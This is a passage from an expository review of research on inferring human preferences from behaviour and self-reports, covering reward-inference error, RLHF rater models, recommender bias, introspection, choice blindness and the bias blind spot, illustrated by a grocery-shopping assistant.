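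Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β separately for each type of feedback. If the assistant used 0.1 for tired evening orders and 3 for considered messages, her one message would shift the odds to 6 to 1 in favour of crispbread. Lowering β for the orders makes the assistant less sure that she wants crisps, but only the message makes crispbread the likelier preference. Ghosal and colleagues found a similar limit in simulations, where fitting β to each person helped when the person was short-sighted but not when they were too optimistic.

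To fit β, they gave seven people a known goal in a grid game with deliberately slippery controls and observed how well each person pursued it. The fitted β gave better results when participants steered through the grid themselves, but made little difference when participants compared two routes, because they already did that nearly perfectly. The assistant can't fit β this way for groceries, because it can't assign the shopper tastes and watch her shop for them.

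*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to a badly wrong reward function. Suppose an assistant's only record is an order for exactly 150 grams of crisps. The person might behave almost exactly as the model predicts for every other amount, but have a peculiar attachment to that one. This barely changes their overall behaviour, because 150 grams is a single point in a continuous range. But it affects the assistant's only observation, so the assistant can infer a completely different reward function.

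They also proved a more encouraging result, which limits the average error under certain conditions:

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

The divergence measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from the person's actual ones, averaged over the situations the person gets into. The theorem requires the probabilities to respond smoothly to what the person wants, and c measures how strongly they respond. Roughly, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, valuing chocolate more must never make them switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues note that some simple navigation problems break this condition. They also assume that the data would single out one reward function if the model of the person were right, which sets aside the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann proved.

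Under these conditions, a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred reward. If tiredness added only 0.1 to the pull of crisps, the assistant would estimate crispbread's advantage at about 0.9 when it is really 1. If tiredness adds 2, the model is badly wrong, and the theorem allows an error large enough for the assistant to conclude that she prefers crisps.

Hong and colleagues tested this on recordings of ten people steering a simulated spacecraft towards a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The system had to infer where the pad was, and its estimates improved as its model of the players shifted from near-perfect flying towards how they really flew. The researchers could measure the improvement because they had placed the pad themselves.

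These findings differ mainly because they concern errors of different sizes. Chan and colleagues simulated strong biases, used a noisy-rationality model with β = 10 in at least some of their comparisons, and penalised misplaced confidence heavily. Hong's pessimistic theorem allows an adversary to design the person around data already recorded. The optimistic theorem averages over the data a person would typically produce, and its guarantee is only useful when the model is nearly right. This suggests that better models of people are worth having, but a designer still needs a way to tell which model is better. In the shopper's case, the designer can't tell from the orders alone whether tiredness adds 2 to the pull of crisps or nothing.

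### Quick choices on platforms

Social media platforms and recommender systems collect far more behaviour than a grocery assistant does, and people do much of it with little thought. As Kleinberg and colleagues warned, spending a long time on a platform can be a sign of impulse rather than enjoyment. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) argues that clicks and views disproportionately reflect fast, emotional reactions, so algorithms learn what people react to rather than what they would choose on reflection.

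Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on prejudice, which tends to be stronger in snap decisions, in *Automating Automaticity*. They asked 981 people to choose four films from a list. Each film came with a stranger's recommendation, and the stranger's randomly assigned name suggested a race and gender. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that counted down in milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and were told this was plenty. The rushed participants were 3.1 percentage points more likely to pick a film if the recommender seemed to belong to their own group. The difference was 1.4 points for the unhurried participants.

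Agan and colleagues then trained one ranking algorithm on the rushed choices and another on the unhurried ones. The first ranked films recommended by the user's own group 2.7 places higher than the others, and the second ranked them about one place higher. An algorithm that assumed the rushed choices reflected people's preferences would therefore overstate how much people cared about who recommended a film.

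Agan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 753 white men and found no statistically significant favouritism in their choices, whether rushed or not. The algorithms still favoured the user's own group, by 3.3 places after rushed choices and 1.9 after unhurried ones. The researchers explain that averaging over many similar choices makes a faint pattern easier for an algorithm to detect, and that ranking can turn a small difference in predicted clicks into several places on a list. But the favouritism measured in the choices was slightly smaller when they were rushed, so this second experiment is weaker evidence that haste was the cause.

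Agan and colleagues also audited Facebook, asking 662 users in the United States to rate how much they wanted to see the posts from people near the top of their News Feed. Among posts that users wanted equally, the feed ranked those by friends of another race lower. The audit found no such bias in Facebook's friend suggestions for 436 of these users. People in a separate survey said they thought more carefully about friend suggestions than about posts. The results in India were similar for Hindus and Muslims. The two algorithms may differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of quick choices. The audit also relied on users' own reports to show that the feed had misjudged them. Users might have hidden a prejudice from the interviewers, though Agan and colleagues point out that the users weren't told the study was about discrimination.

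*Recommended Selves* (2026) draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in the 1970s that learning people's preferences requires introspection and discussion as well as observing their choices. There is recent evidence that asking helps. The film recommendation site MovieLens asked users to predict how they would rate films they hadn't yet seen, and *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that their predictions were more accurate than those of recommender systems. Ratings are an unreliable measure, since the same user can rate a film differently on different occasions, and showing people a predicted rating pulls their own towards it. Making a prediction oneself might have the same effect. Still, if the shopper can predict what she will enjoy better than a system trained on her past behaviour, that is a reason to ask her before she orders as well as afterwards.

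### What raters have in mind

The work on named biases and on errors in β mostly dates from before 2025, and Chan and colleagues described theirs as an analysis rather than a practical algorithm. In 2019, researchers tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour without specifying them in advance, and concluded that this was difficult without prior knowledge. Noisy rationality is still the usual assumption. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues described it as ubiquitous in learning from human feedback in their 2026 paper *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Newer research has mostly kept the formula but applied it to a different quantity, or tried to change how people give their ratings.

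One such change concerns what raters look at when they compare two clips of an AI's behaviour. The usual model adds up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe a clip in which a car speeds towards a wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another in which a car scrapes the wall while escaping a crash. The sum of rewards is higher in the first clip, because only the second contains any damage. Most people would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues therefore propose that people judge each clip by its "regret", or how far its decisions fall short of the best ones available:

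regret of an action = value of the best action − value of the action taken

Regret in this sense is different from the feeling of regret. If the shopper sensibly buys six bags of crisps for guests who then cancel, she may feel bad, but her regret is zero. If she orders crisps every evening against her own interests and never thinks about it, her regret grows with every bag. A "regret-based" system therefore differs from Armstrong's proposal, which was to treat the regret people feel and express as evidence of what they want.

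Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game in which every outcome had a stated dollar value, and collected 1,812 preferences from 50 of them. The regret model had an average log loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed rewards and 0.69 for guessing. It typically assigned a probability of about 57 per cent to the answer a person actually gave, compared with about 54 per cent for summed rewards. The improvement is modest, but with small amounts of data the regret model also led to near-optimal play more often.

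The regret model assumes that raters know what the best course would have been, and that the AI could follow it. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues question the second assumption in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025). A short road along a cliff suits a perfect driver, but someone who expects the car to swerve will prefer a longer road away from the edge. An assistant could similarly misread a shopper who rejects its offer to order fresh fish. She may like fish but doubt that the assistant would choose a good one.

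Dandekar and colleagues showed people a video of a self-driving car handling traffic well, a video of one drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video. Everyone then compared clips of legal driving, one faster and one more cautious. Among the 138 people in the final analysis, those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, and the analysis used only answers given with extreme confidence. The result suggests that beliefs about the AI affect ratings, but gives little indication of how much in ordinary use.

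In a separate simulation, Dandekar and colleagues varied how often an AI moved at random and how often the rater training it thought it did. The AI usually did better when the rater's belief was correct, but not always. When half the moves were random, the AI scored −7.4 if the rater knew the true rate and −8.5 if the rater expected no random moves. But when only a tenth of the moves were random, the AI did better with the rater who expected none.

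Another approach is to change the raters' behaviour to fit the model. Using a similar delivery game, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained ten people to judge clips by summed rewards and ten others to judge them by regret. Each group's answers moved towards the model it had been taught. The system learned better reward functions from people trained in regret than from untrained people. Training in summed rewards gave comparatively poor results, even though people's answers fitted that model more closely.

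In a follow-up, people learned to judge clips from one game by either summed rewards or regret, then rated clips from another. Only the summed-reward training carried over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret tired people out, and suggest teaching them to judge it by intuition. Regret training also had less room to improve the ratings, because untrained people's ratings already fitted the regret model more closely than trained people's ratings fitted the summed-reward model.

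Raters may also choose their answers to influence what an AI learns. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people changed their answers when they believed these would train an AI, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. The shopper might likewise call the crisps a mistake because she wants a strict assistant, even if she would happily eat them tonight. In the delivery game, researchers could have spotted such answers because they had told everyone what each outcome was worth. An assistant doesn't know what each outcome is worth to the shopper, so it could mistake her attempt to teach it for a report about her past choices.

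## How well people can report the way they chose

The shopper says that she buys crisps because she is tired. If she is right, the assistant can correct for tiredness and get much closer to what she wants. She might be remembering how the crisps appealed to her on those evenings, or she might be guessing, as a friend could, that tired people buy snacks. Only a memory would give her introspective access, meaning knowledge of her own mental processes that an outside observer of the same behaviour lacks. Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how much introspective access people have.

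### Explanations that an observer could have given

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. From left to right, the pairs were chosen by 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of people. These percentages come from a later paper, as cited in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* (Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani). Nobody mentioned the position of the stockings when asked for their reasons, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers suggested it.

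Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by asking what would plausibly cause it, using theories they share with those around them, rather than by recalling how they decided. The knit of a stocking seems a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its place on a table. This also leads people to name causes that had no effect. In another experiment, students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise made no detectable difference to their ratings of the film, but 55 per cent of those who heard it said it had lowered at least one rating.

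Nisbett and Bellows compared people's reports with observers' guesses. Participants read a woman's job application and rated her. The researchers varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee at the interview. Participants then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Observers who never saw the application guessed the effects from one-line descriptions. For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For liking, sympathy and flexibility, the participants' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11 respectively, and the observers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspective access only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. If the shopper's remark about tiredness is no more accurate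 than such a guess, it adds nothing to what the assistant already knows about tired people.

These experiments can't show that any particular person was wrong. In one, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Cues like this doubled the frequency of the intended answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Half of the students who gave such an answer would therefore have given it anyway, and a student who explained that "my mother uses Tide" may have been right. The evidence from the job application has a similar weakness. Each participant read only one version, so nobody could see what difference a detail made, and each correlation is based on only five details.

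Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Researchers still disagree about why position matters, so it isn't surprising that shoppers couldn't say. Nakajima and colleagues review studies in which people preferred the middle item, and one in which people preferred the right only when they were in a hurry. In their own experiment, participants wore a blood-pressure cuff on one arm, which led them to take goods with the other hand. Those using the right hand took 62 per cent of their items from the rightmost row, and those using the left hand took 63 per cent from the leftmost.

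### A hundred choices between homes

A better test would measure how each person chooses and compare that with what the same person reports. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) reports five studies that did this, with 723 people who made choices and 421 observers. Each chooser made 100 choices between two options that differed in nine attributes. In two studies the options were imaginary homes to rent, with attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. In another they were real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The instructions told people to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it.

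The analysis assumes that people value an option by weighing its attributes:

value = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉

Each *a* is the option's score on one attribute, and each *w*, between −1 and 1, is how much the person cares about that attribute. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen 0.2, and ignores everything else. A large home with a poor kitchen (0.9 and 0.2) is worth about 0.72 to them, and a smaller home with a fine kitchen (0.5 and 0.9) about 0.56. The choice formula from the first section turns these values into probabilities. Morris and colleagues found the weights that best fitted each person's 100 choices and compared them with the weights the person reported.

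The two sets of weights matched well. Their average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Leaving out everyone who did so lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

People knew much less about how they had combined the attributes. Instead of weighing everything, a person may decide on one attribute alone, count every attribute they care about equally, or note which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. These shortcuts, called heuristics, can change the choice. Someone who counted size and kitchen equally would choose the smaller home, with a score of 1.4 to 1.1. Full weighing, the shortcuts and their combinations make six possible methods. Only 35 and 36 per cent of people in the studies of homes, and 47 per cent in the study of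 films, correctly identified their own method, compared with about 17 per cent expected from guessing. Some of these failures may be measurement errors, because the analysis also misidentified the heuristics of some simulated people whose methods the researchers knew.

To apply Nisbett and Wilson's test, Morris and colleagues showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid the observer for accurate guesses about how that participant had chosen. The choosers did better, although nobody paid them for accuracy. Their average correlation was 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films. They were also 24 to 35 per cent more likely to identify the right method.

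The choosers may have done better than the observers by drawing on other knowledge about themselves, such as memories of flats they had turned down, rather than by introspection. Morris and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and neither were observers who resembled their chooser in traits such as age and race. The distinction hardly matters for an assistant, since either way the person knows something that the observers couldn't work out from the choices.

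But an assistant may be a better observer than a person. Morris and colleagues calculated the "true" weights from the choices themselves, and simulations showed that the analysis needed 100 choices to measure one person's weights accurately. A program with that many choices could therefore recover the weights without asking anyone. Reports are more useful when there are few choices to learn from. For example, someone who has just moved to a new city can tell a letting agent in a minute that they care most about traffic.

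The results for weights would have surprised most experts. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 people, mostly academics who study decisions, and asked them to predict the results. On average, they predicted a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted more. But they expected 36 per cent of participants to identify their method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

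Individuals ranged from near-perfect accuracy to worse than chance, and it is hard to tell in advance who will be accurate. Participants filled in questionnaires about how much they reflect on themselves and how much insight they have, and took tests of attention and reasoning, but none of these measures significantly predicted accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons. A shopper who says she knows herself well may therefore be no better at explaining her orders than one who doesn't. The main results don't include a test of whether people who were surer of their reports were also more accurate.

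The task also differs from using a shopping app at home in the evening. A table listed every difference between the two options, and people had to wait seven seconds before choosing. There was no temptation, salesperson or advert. The analysis assumed that each person used the same weights throughout, but the shopper claims that hers change when she is tired. A fitted weight also describes how someone chose, which may differ from how they wanted to choose, so a person may correctly report that price decided everything and still think that it shouldn't have.

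### Reasons for choices people did not make

Confabulation means giving a sincere but invented explanation of one's own behaviour. The best-known examples come from people whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a picture of a chicken's claw to the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half. The patient then pointed to matching pictures, choosing a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The left half of his brain, which controlled speech, hadn't seen the snow, and he explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. The case shows that people can invent a reason without realising it, but not how often healthy people do, because the halves of a healthy brain share the information that his left half lacked.

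In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues used a card trick to produce something similar in healthy people. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 rounds, the experimenter secretly handed over the photograph the participant had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps immediately, and no more than 26 per cent including those they mentioned later. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness".

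Most participants then explained a choice they hadn't made. Some praised a feature that only the rejected woman had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. In *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson et al. (2006) later compared the wording of the two kinds of explanation and also found very few differences. An assistant with only the shopper's explanation would therefore struggle to tell whether she had invented it. But some participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, so they had not entirely lost track of their real choice.

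Choice blindness also occurs with food. In tests at a market, reported in *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall et al., 2010), people noticed no more than half of the swaps, even between jams as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* repeated the experiment with faces on a computer in Singapore, where participants noticed 16.9 per cent of swaps immediately. The detection rate depends on the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people noticed 34 per cent of swaps between neutral faces but only 18 per cent between sad ones.

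How many swaps people report also depends on when researchers ask. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, adolescents mentioned only about 10 per cent of swaps at once but more than half in retrospect. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, participants identified someone and researchers then altered their decision. Participants noticed 19 per cent of the changes immediately and 61 per cent at some point. Some may have noticed a swap but kept quiet, while others may have persuaded themselves afterwards that they had noticed.

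Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, argue that many people notice the swap but keep quiet. They ran two computer experiments with 64 participants and measured the participants' pupils, which widen when people are surprised. The pupils widened after swaps whether or not the participant said anything, and people often admitted later that they had noticed. The reasons for silence listed in a questionnaire included thinking that they had pressed the wrong key or that the swap was part of the experiment. The researchers conclude that people are much less blind to their choices than earlier studies implied. However, their design made swaps easier to notice, because swaps occurred in eight of 30 rounds and participants had five seconds to look at each picture before speaking. Pupils can probably also widen at a surprise the person isn't aware of. Even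 so, the finding weakens the case that people who explain a swapped choice really believe they made it.

An assistant could easily create the same situation. If it orders the salted crisps by mistake and a week later asks the shopper why she chose them, she may still give a reason, so her answer is poor evidence that she chose them.

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tried to detect what people had chosen without relying on their word. They showed 30 participants an overlaid face and spiral and asked them to focus on either one. The two images changed in alternating rhythms, so a program could use electrical signals from the scalp to estimate which one a person was attending to. The screen then displayed the program's answer or, in a quarter of rounds, the opposite one. Participants knew this feedback could be false. They reported what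 they had attended to and how sure they were.

People's reports of how they chose matched the program's estimate 71 per cent of the time after true feedback and 57 per cent after false feedback. They therefore relied partly on what they were told and partly on something internal. They were more likely to go along with false feedback when the signal of their own choice was weak and variable. Confident reports were more accurate than unconfident ones after true feedback (80 per cent versus 58 per cent), but less accurate after false feedback (46 per cent versus 66 per cent).

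The last result needs some caution, because the program was right only about 78 per cent of the time when the researchers tested it on known targets. When it was wrong, the supposedly false feedback was true. If it was as accurate in the main experiment, this happened in about 22 of every 100 rounds with false feedback. Participants who honestly agreed with that feedback would have counted as confabulating, and would probably have felt confident. Rebouillat and colleagues classed about 43 in 100 reports as confabulations, so as many as half of these could have been correct. They checked that the program's errors didn't explain the link between weak signals and inaccurate reports, but the apparent confidence of confabulators is less certain. The drop from 71 to 57 per cent is more secure, because the researchers decided which rounds would have false feedback before the experiment began.

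This suggests that people are easiest to mislead about choices they barely thought about. The shopper may clearly remember why she picked her flat but barely remember buying her fortieth bag of crisps. If a friend or an app has offered a reason for buying the crisps, she may adopt it and feel sure of it.

### Coming to like what one chose

People can also lose sight of a mistake because their preferences shift towards what they chose. The usual experiment has people rate some items, choose between items that they rated about equally, and rate them all again. The ratings of chosen items tend to rise and those of rejected items to fall. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference change and measure it by the "spread":

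spread = change in the chosen item's rating − change in the rejected item's rating

For decades, the standard explanation was cognitive dissonance, the theory that people feel uneasy about having given something up and ease the feeling by persuading themselves that they chose well.

In 2010, Chen and Risen pointed out that a spread can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose the shopper's true liking is 60 for crisps and 50 for nuts, but on the day of her first rating she happens to give each 55. She will probably choose the crisps, and her second ratings will probably be closer to 60 and 50. That produces a spread of 10, although she likes both snacks as much as before. To measure this effect, Chen and Risen had some people give both sets of ratings before making any choices.

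*Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose* (Lee and Daunizeau, 2020) used the same method with 123 people and pictures of sweet snacks. The average spread was 5.0 points when people made their choices between the first and second ratings, and 2.6 points when they chose after both. Only about half of the apparent change therefore depended on having chosen.

Lee and Daunizeau think that people change their minds while choosing, because a hard choice makes them consider the options more carefully. Someone may notice for the first time that the nuts would go well with their tea. If so, ratings of the chosen and rejected options should move further apart when people were unsure of their first ratings, and when they ended up confident in their choice. Dissonance theory would predict the reverse, they argue, because people should feel most uneasy about choices they aren't confident in. The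 results fitted Lee and Daunizeau's account, which is evidence that some preference change happens during the choice, though they acknowledge that dissonance theorists had never made the prediction they tested.

In the Singapore study of choice blindness, when participants explained a choice, their preferences shifted towards the face they had been led to believe they had chosen, even if they had really rejected it. More careful thought can't explain this, because thinking harder during the choice should have made them like the face they really chose more. The shift lasted for minutes but had gone when the researchers tested people again days or weeks later. Dissonance might be responsible, or simply having to think of something nice to say about the face. The broader evidence for dissonance is mixed. A large attempt to replicate another of the theory's main experiments failed. Sleegers et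 al. (2024), who took part in it, say in *When replication fails* that this doesn't disprove the theory.

The explanation matters to anyone who wants to find mistakes by asking about them. If the shopper discovered while choosing that she prefers crisps to nuts, her later rating is better evidence of what she wants than her earlier one. If she chose carelessly and then persuaded herself that she liked her choice, the later rating won't reveal the mistake. She may not even remember that she once felt differently. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell in which students wrote essays against their own views. The students' opinions moved towards what they had written, but they said they had held these new opinions a week earlier.

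Such changes would lower the hit rate, the share of real mistakes that people report as mistakes. They give no reason to expect a higher false-alarm rate, the share of sound choices that people report as mistakes. An assistant should therefore infer little from the shopper's silence about an order. A complaint is more informative, since she made it despite a tendency to approve of what she had bought. The assistant could also ask for her ratings before she shops, so that she can compare them with her later view.

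### Which causes people know

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosopher's reply to the stocking survey, argues that sceptics test whether people know what caused a mental process, when introspection is about the process itself. For example, a woman in the survey might have compared the four pairs and found the last one the softest. She could report this correctly without knowing that it seemed softest because it came last. The paper also argues that sceptics mistake reasoning and looking back for introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) supports this second point, since it limits introspection to what is in a person's mind now or was there a moment ago. By that definition, the shopper's Sunday message about Thursday evening comes from memory and reasoning.

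This is a good defence of introspection, and it fits the evidence. Morris and colleagues asked people about the process, meaning what they had weighed and how, and many answered well. But it doesn't help much with the shopper's diagnosis, because she claims that tiredness caused her to buy the crisps, and on this argument introspection can't settle claims about causes.

People are therefore most reliable about features they deliberately compared. If the shopper says she switched brands because of the price, the assistant should usually believe her. She is less reliable about how she weighed price against taste, since most participants couldn't correctly identify the method they had used to choose a home. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people can also report rules they have learned, such as how a stockbroker is supposed to judge a share, and that they have private knowledge of their plans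 and what they were paying attention to.

Conditions surrounding the choice, such as the order of the items on the screen, how hungry she was and what was missing from the shelf, are harder to report. Nisbett and Wilson expect people to overlook such conditions unless someone mentions them, and then to overestimate their influence if they sound plausible. They also expect people to look for causes as large as the effects. In one study, people with insomnia blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked an overheated room or smoking before bed. She might similarly blame exhaustion for months of unwanted crisps, when the main cause is that the app lists crisps first. Explanations probably become more conventional with time, because people forget the details and fill the gaps with what usually causes such things.

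A conventional explanation can still be right, and the assistant can check this one by comparing the shopper's orders on her days off with those after long shifts. It could also ask her about the cause just after she adds the crisps, when she can say what she was looking at and what she felt like eating, and wait until Sunday to ask whether she should have bought them.

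## Why people miss their own biases

If the shopper keeps buying crisps because the app lists them first, she probably won't mention it, though she might easily suspect it of someone else. Psychologists call the tendency to see oneself as less biased than other people the bias blind spot. *Agency and self-other asymmetries in perceived bias and shortcomings* (Chandrashekar, Yeung and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of doctors who thought that gifts from drug companies strongly affected their colleagues' judgement but not their own. An assistant that waits for people to report their mistakes may hear very little about such errors.

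### Rating oneself and the average person

Pronin, Lin and Ross first demonstrated the blind spot in 2002. Participants read about eight biases, such as taking credit for successes while blaming failures on circumstances, and rated how strongly they and the average American showed each one. On the whole they rated themselves as less biased. They also rated three ordinary shortcomings: procrastination, fear of public speaking and underestimating how long a task will take. On these, their ratings of themselves and of others did not differ significantly.

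The original samples averaged only 55 people. Chandrashekar and colleagues registered their plans in advance and repeated the work with 969. On a nine-point scale, 45 students in Hong Kong rated themselves 0.75 points less biased than the average student. Two samples of American online workers, with 303 and 621 people, rated themselves 1.15 and 1.80 points less biased than others. The combined effect size was d = −1.00 (95 per cent confidence interval −1.33 to −0.67), where d is the average difference divided by how much that difference varies from person to person. If the differences follow a bell curve, a d of −1 means that about 84 per cent of people consider themselves less biased than average. The Hong Kong students already knew about biases in judgement, so this knowledge doesn't seem to remove the blind spot, although their sample was small.

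Unlike the original study, the replication also found that people thought they were less prone than others to shortcomings such as procrastination (d = −0.34). Chandrashekar and colleagues think the 2002 samples were too small to detect this. The gap was still clearly larger for biases than for shortcomings, as Pronin, Lin and Ross had predicted.

The shopper is therefore more likely to mention in her Sunday message that she gave in to crisps on a tired evening than that she bought whatever the app listed first. Giving in to crisps is much like procrastinating, because she can remember meaning to do one thing and see that she did another. She has no broken resolution to remember when she buys the first item listed.

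People also resist correction. In another part of the replication, participants compared themselves with the average person on traits such as dependability and objectivity, and mostly rated themselves better. After reading that most people do this, only 18 per cent of the 621 American participants accepted that their self-ratings were more favourable than objective measures would be. Some of the rest may have been right, since many people are more dependable than average.

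### Looking inward for signs of bias

The usual explanation is that people judge themselves and others on different evidence. Carey Morewedge, a professor of marketing, gives an example in Boston University's *Can the Bias in Algorithms Help Us See Our Own?* (2024). Someone who has invited only men to speak on a panel may recall no thought about gender and conclude that gender played no part. An audience member, who can't inspect the organiser's thoughts, sees only men on the panel and suspects bias.

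The organiser's search is poor evidence because it would probably find nothing whether or not there was a bias. Many biases work through associations that people don't notice. The shopper might correctly remember wanting something salty and conclude that the screen's layout had no effect on her. People can miss a bias by treating an incomplete memory as complete, even if they don't invent reasons for their choices as the previous section described.

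In 2007, Pronin and Kugler asked people how they had arrived at their ratings of their own and other people's bias. Participants said they relied more on introspection when judging themselves and more on how people generally behave when judging others. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, asked 404 people the same questions and got a weaker result. Their participants said they relied more on general behaviour than on introspection in both cases, though the difference was larger when they judged others. People who reported using introspection much more for themselves than for others had slightly larger blind spots, but this explained only about 1 per cent of the variation.

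Mandel and colleagues conclude that introspection may not be the main cause of the differences between people. But their test, like the 2007 test, relied on people's reports of how they had made a judgement. In the experiments on choosing homes, most people couldn't correctly identify the method they had used. Participants in the two bias studies may also have looked inward for signs of bias without realising it. If so, neither study measures the mechanism well.

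### Self-image and the wording of the task

Another explanation is that people want to think well of themselves, and being biased sounds bad. Cruz and Mata (2025) tested this idea in *Motivated bias blind spot* and found that how much bias people admit to depends on how desirable the bias is. The introspective explanation doesn't predict this by itself, because a flattering bias should be as hard to notice as an embarrassing one. But self-image alone doesn't readily explain why the gap is so much larger for biases than for procrastination, which is also unflattering. Both explanations are probably partly right.

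People can also recognise a bias and approve of it. *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning* reports that people felt justified in believing morally desirable claims even when they thought they lacked evidence. They recognised that their morals had influenced their judgement and still considered their reasoning ideal. Suppose the shopper believes that fair-trade coffee tastes better and readily admits that her sympathies help persuade her. She won't report the purchase as a mistake, even though she has noticed the bias.

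Mandel and colleagues favour a third explanation, that much of the effect comes from how researchers describe the task. Researchers often begin by telling participants that psychologists have found a certain tendency in people. A participant who believes this has a good reason to rate the average person as biased, but has learned nothing about themselves in particular. If this explanation is right, a person who rates others as more biased than themselves may be following the information they were given.

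In support, Mandel and colleagues found that 74 per cent of the 653 people in their first experiment placed others above the midpoint of the scale, while only 50 per cent placed themselves there. In the second experiment the figures were 78 and 62 per cent. Self-ratings also varied more from person to person than ratings of others. Neither finding is decisive. If people rate others as more biased for any reason, more of those ratings will fall above the midpoint. Self-ratings should also vary more in any case, because each participant rates a different person, whereas they all rate the same "average respondent".

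A result from 2002 supports this explanation better. Participants who also rated one of their parents considered that parent about as free of bias as themselves. Introspection alone can't explain this, because people can't introspect into a parent's mind. The wording explanation can, since people know too much about their parents to treat them as the average person. Self-image could also explain it, if people extend the same generosity to those they love. *Everyone I Don't Like Is Biased* (2026) notes that researchers know less about how people judge the biases of those they know well and have strong feelings about.

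### What the gap does not measure

Even if the wording explained the whole gap, people might still miss many of their own biases. The blind spot is a difference between two ratings, and it doesn't measure how often someone overlooks a particular biased choice. Suppose one shopper rates her own bias 6 out of 7 and other people's 7, and reports 80 per cent of her purchases that a bias spoiled. Another rates both 4 and reports none of hers. Only the first shopper has a blind spot, although she has the higher hit rate.

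The same difference can also have more than one cause. In both of Mandel's experiments, people who did better on a test of reasoning had slightly larger blind spots. This was because they rated themselves as less biased in the first experiment and others as more biased in the second.

The second experiment also tested whether people showed six biases. Each participant saw one of two versions of a task, and the researchers measured each bias by how far the answers to the two versions differed. In the anchoring task, for example, the average estimate was 190 for one version and 845 for the other. The table shows the size of each bias next to people's ratings, which ran from 1 to 7.

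| Bias | Rating of oneself | Rating of others | Measured size of the bias (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable | 4.30 | 4.71 | 2.17 |
| Anchoring on an irrelevant number | 3.93 | 4.46 | 1.40 |
| Taking credit for success but not failure | 4.46 | 5.03 | 0.79 |
| Judging a decision by its outcome | 4.60 | 5.11 | 0.67 |
| Thinking a specific event likelier than a general one that includes it | 4.50 | 4.75 | 0.56 |
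| Assuming that attractive people have other good qualities | 4.36 | 4.97 | 0.28 |

People gave the two strongest biases the lowest ratings, both for themselves and for others. This may be chance, since the experiment tested only six biases with one task each, but it suggests that people misjudge which biases are strong in general, besides being too kind to themselves. The size of someone's blind spot for a bias generally didn't predict how much of that bias they showed. The only exception was the bias towards attractive people, which was smaller in people with a larger blind spot for it. However, a single task measures one person's bias poorly, so the experiment could easily have missed weak links.

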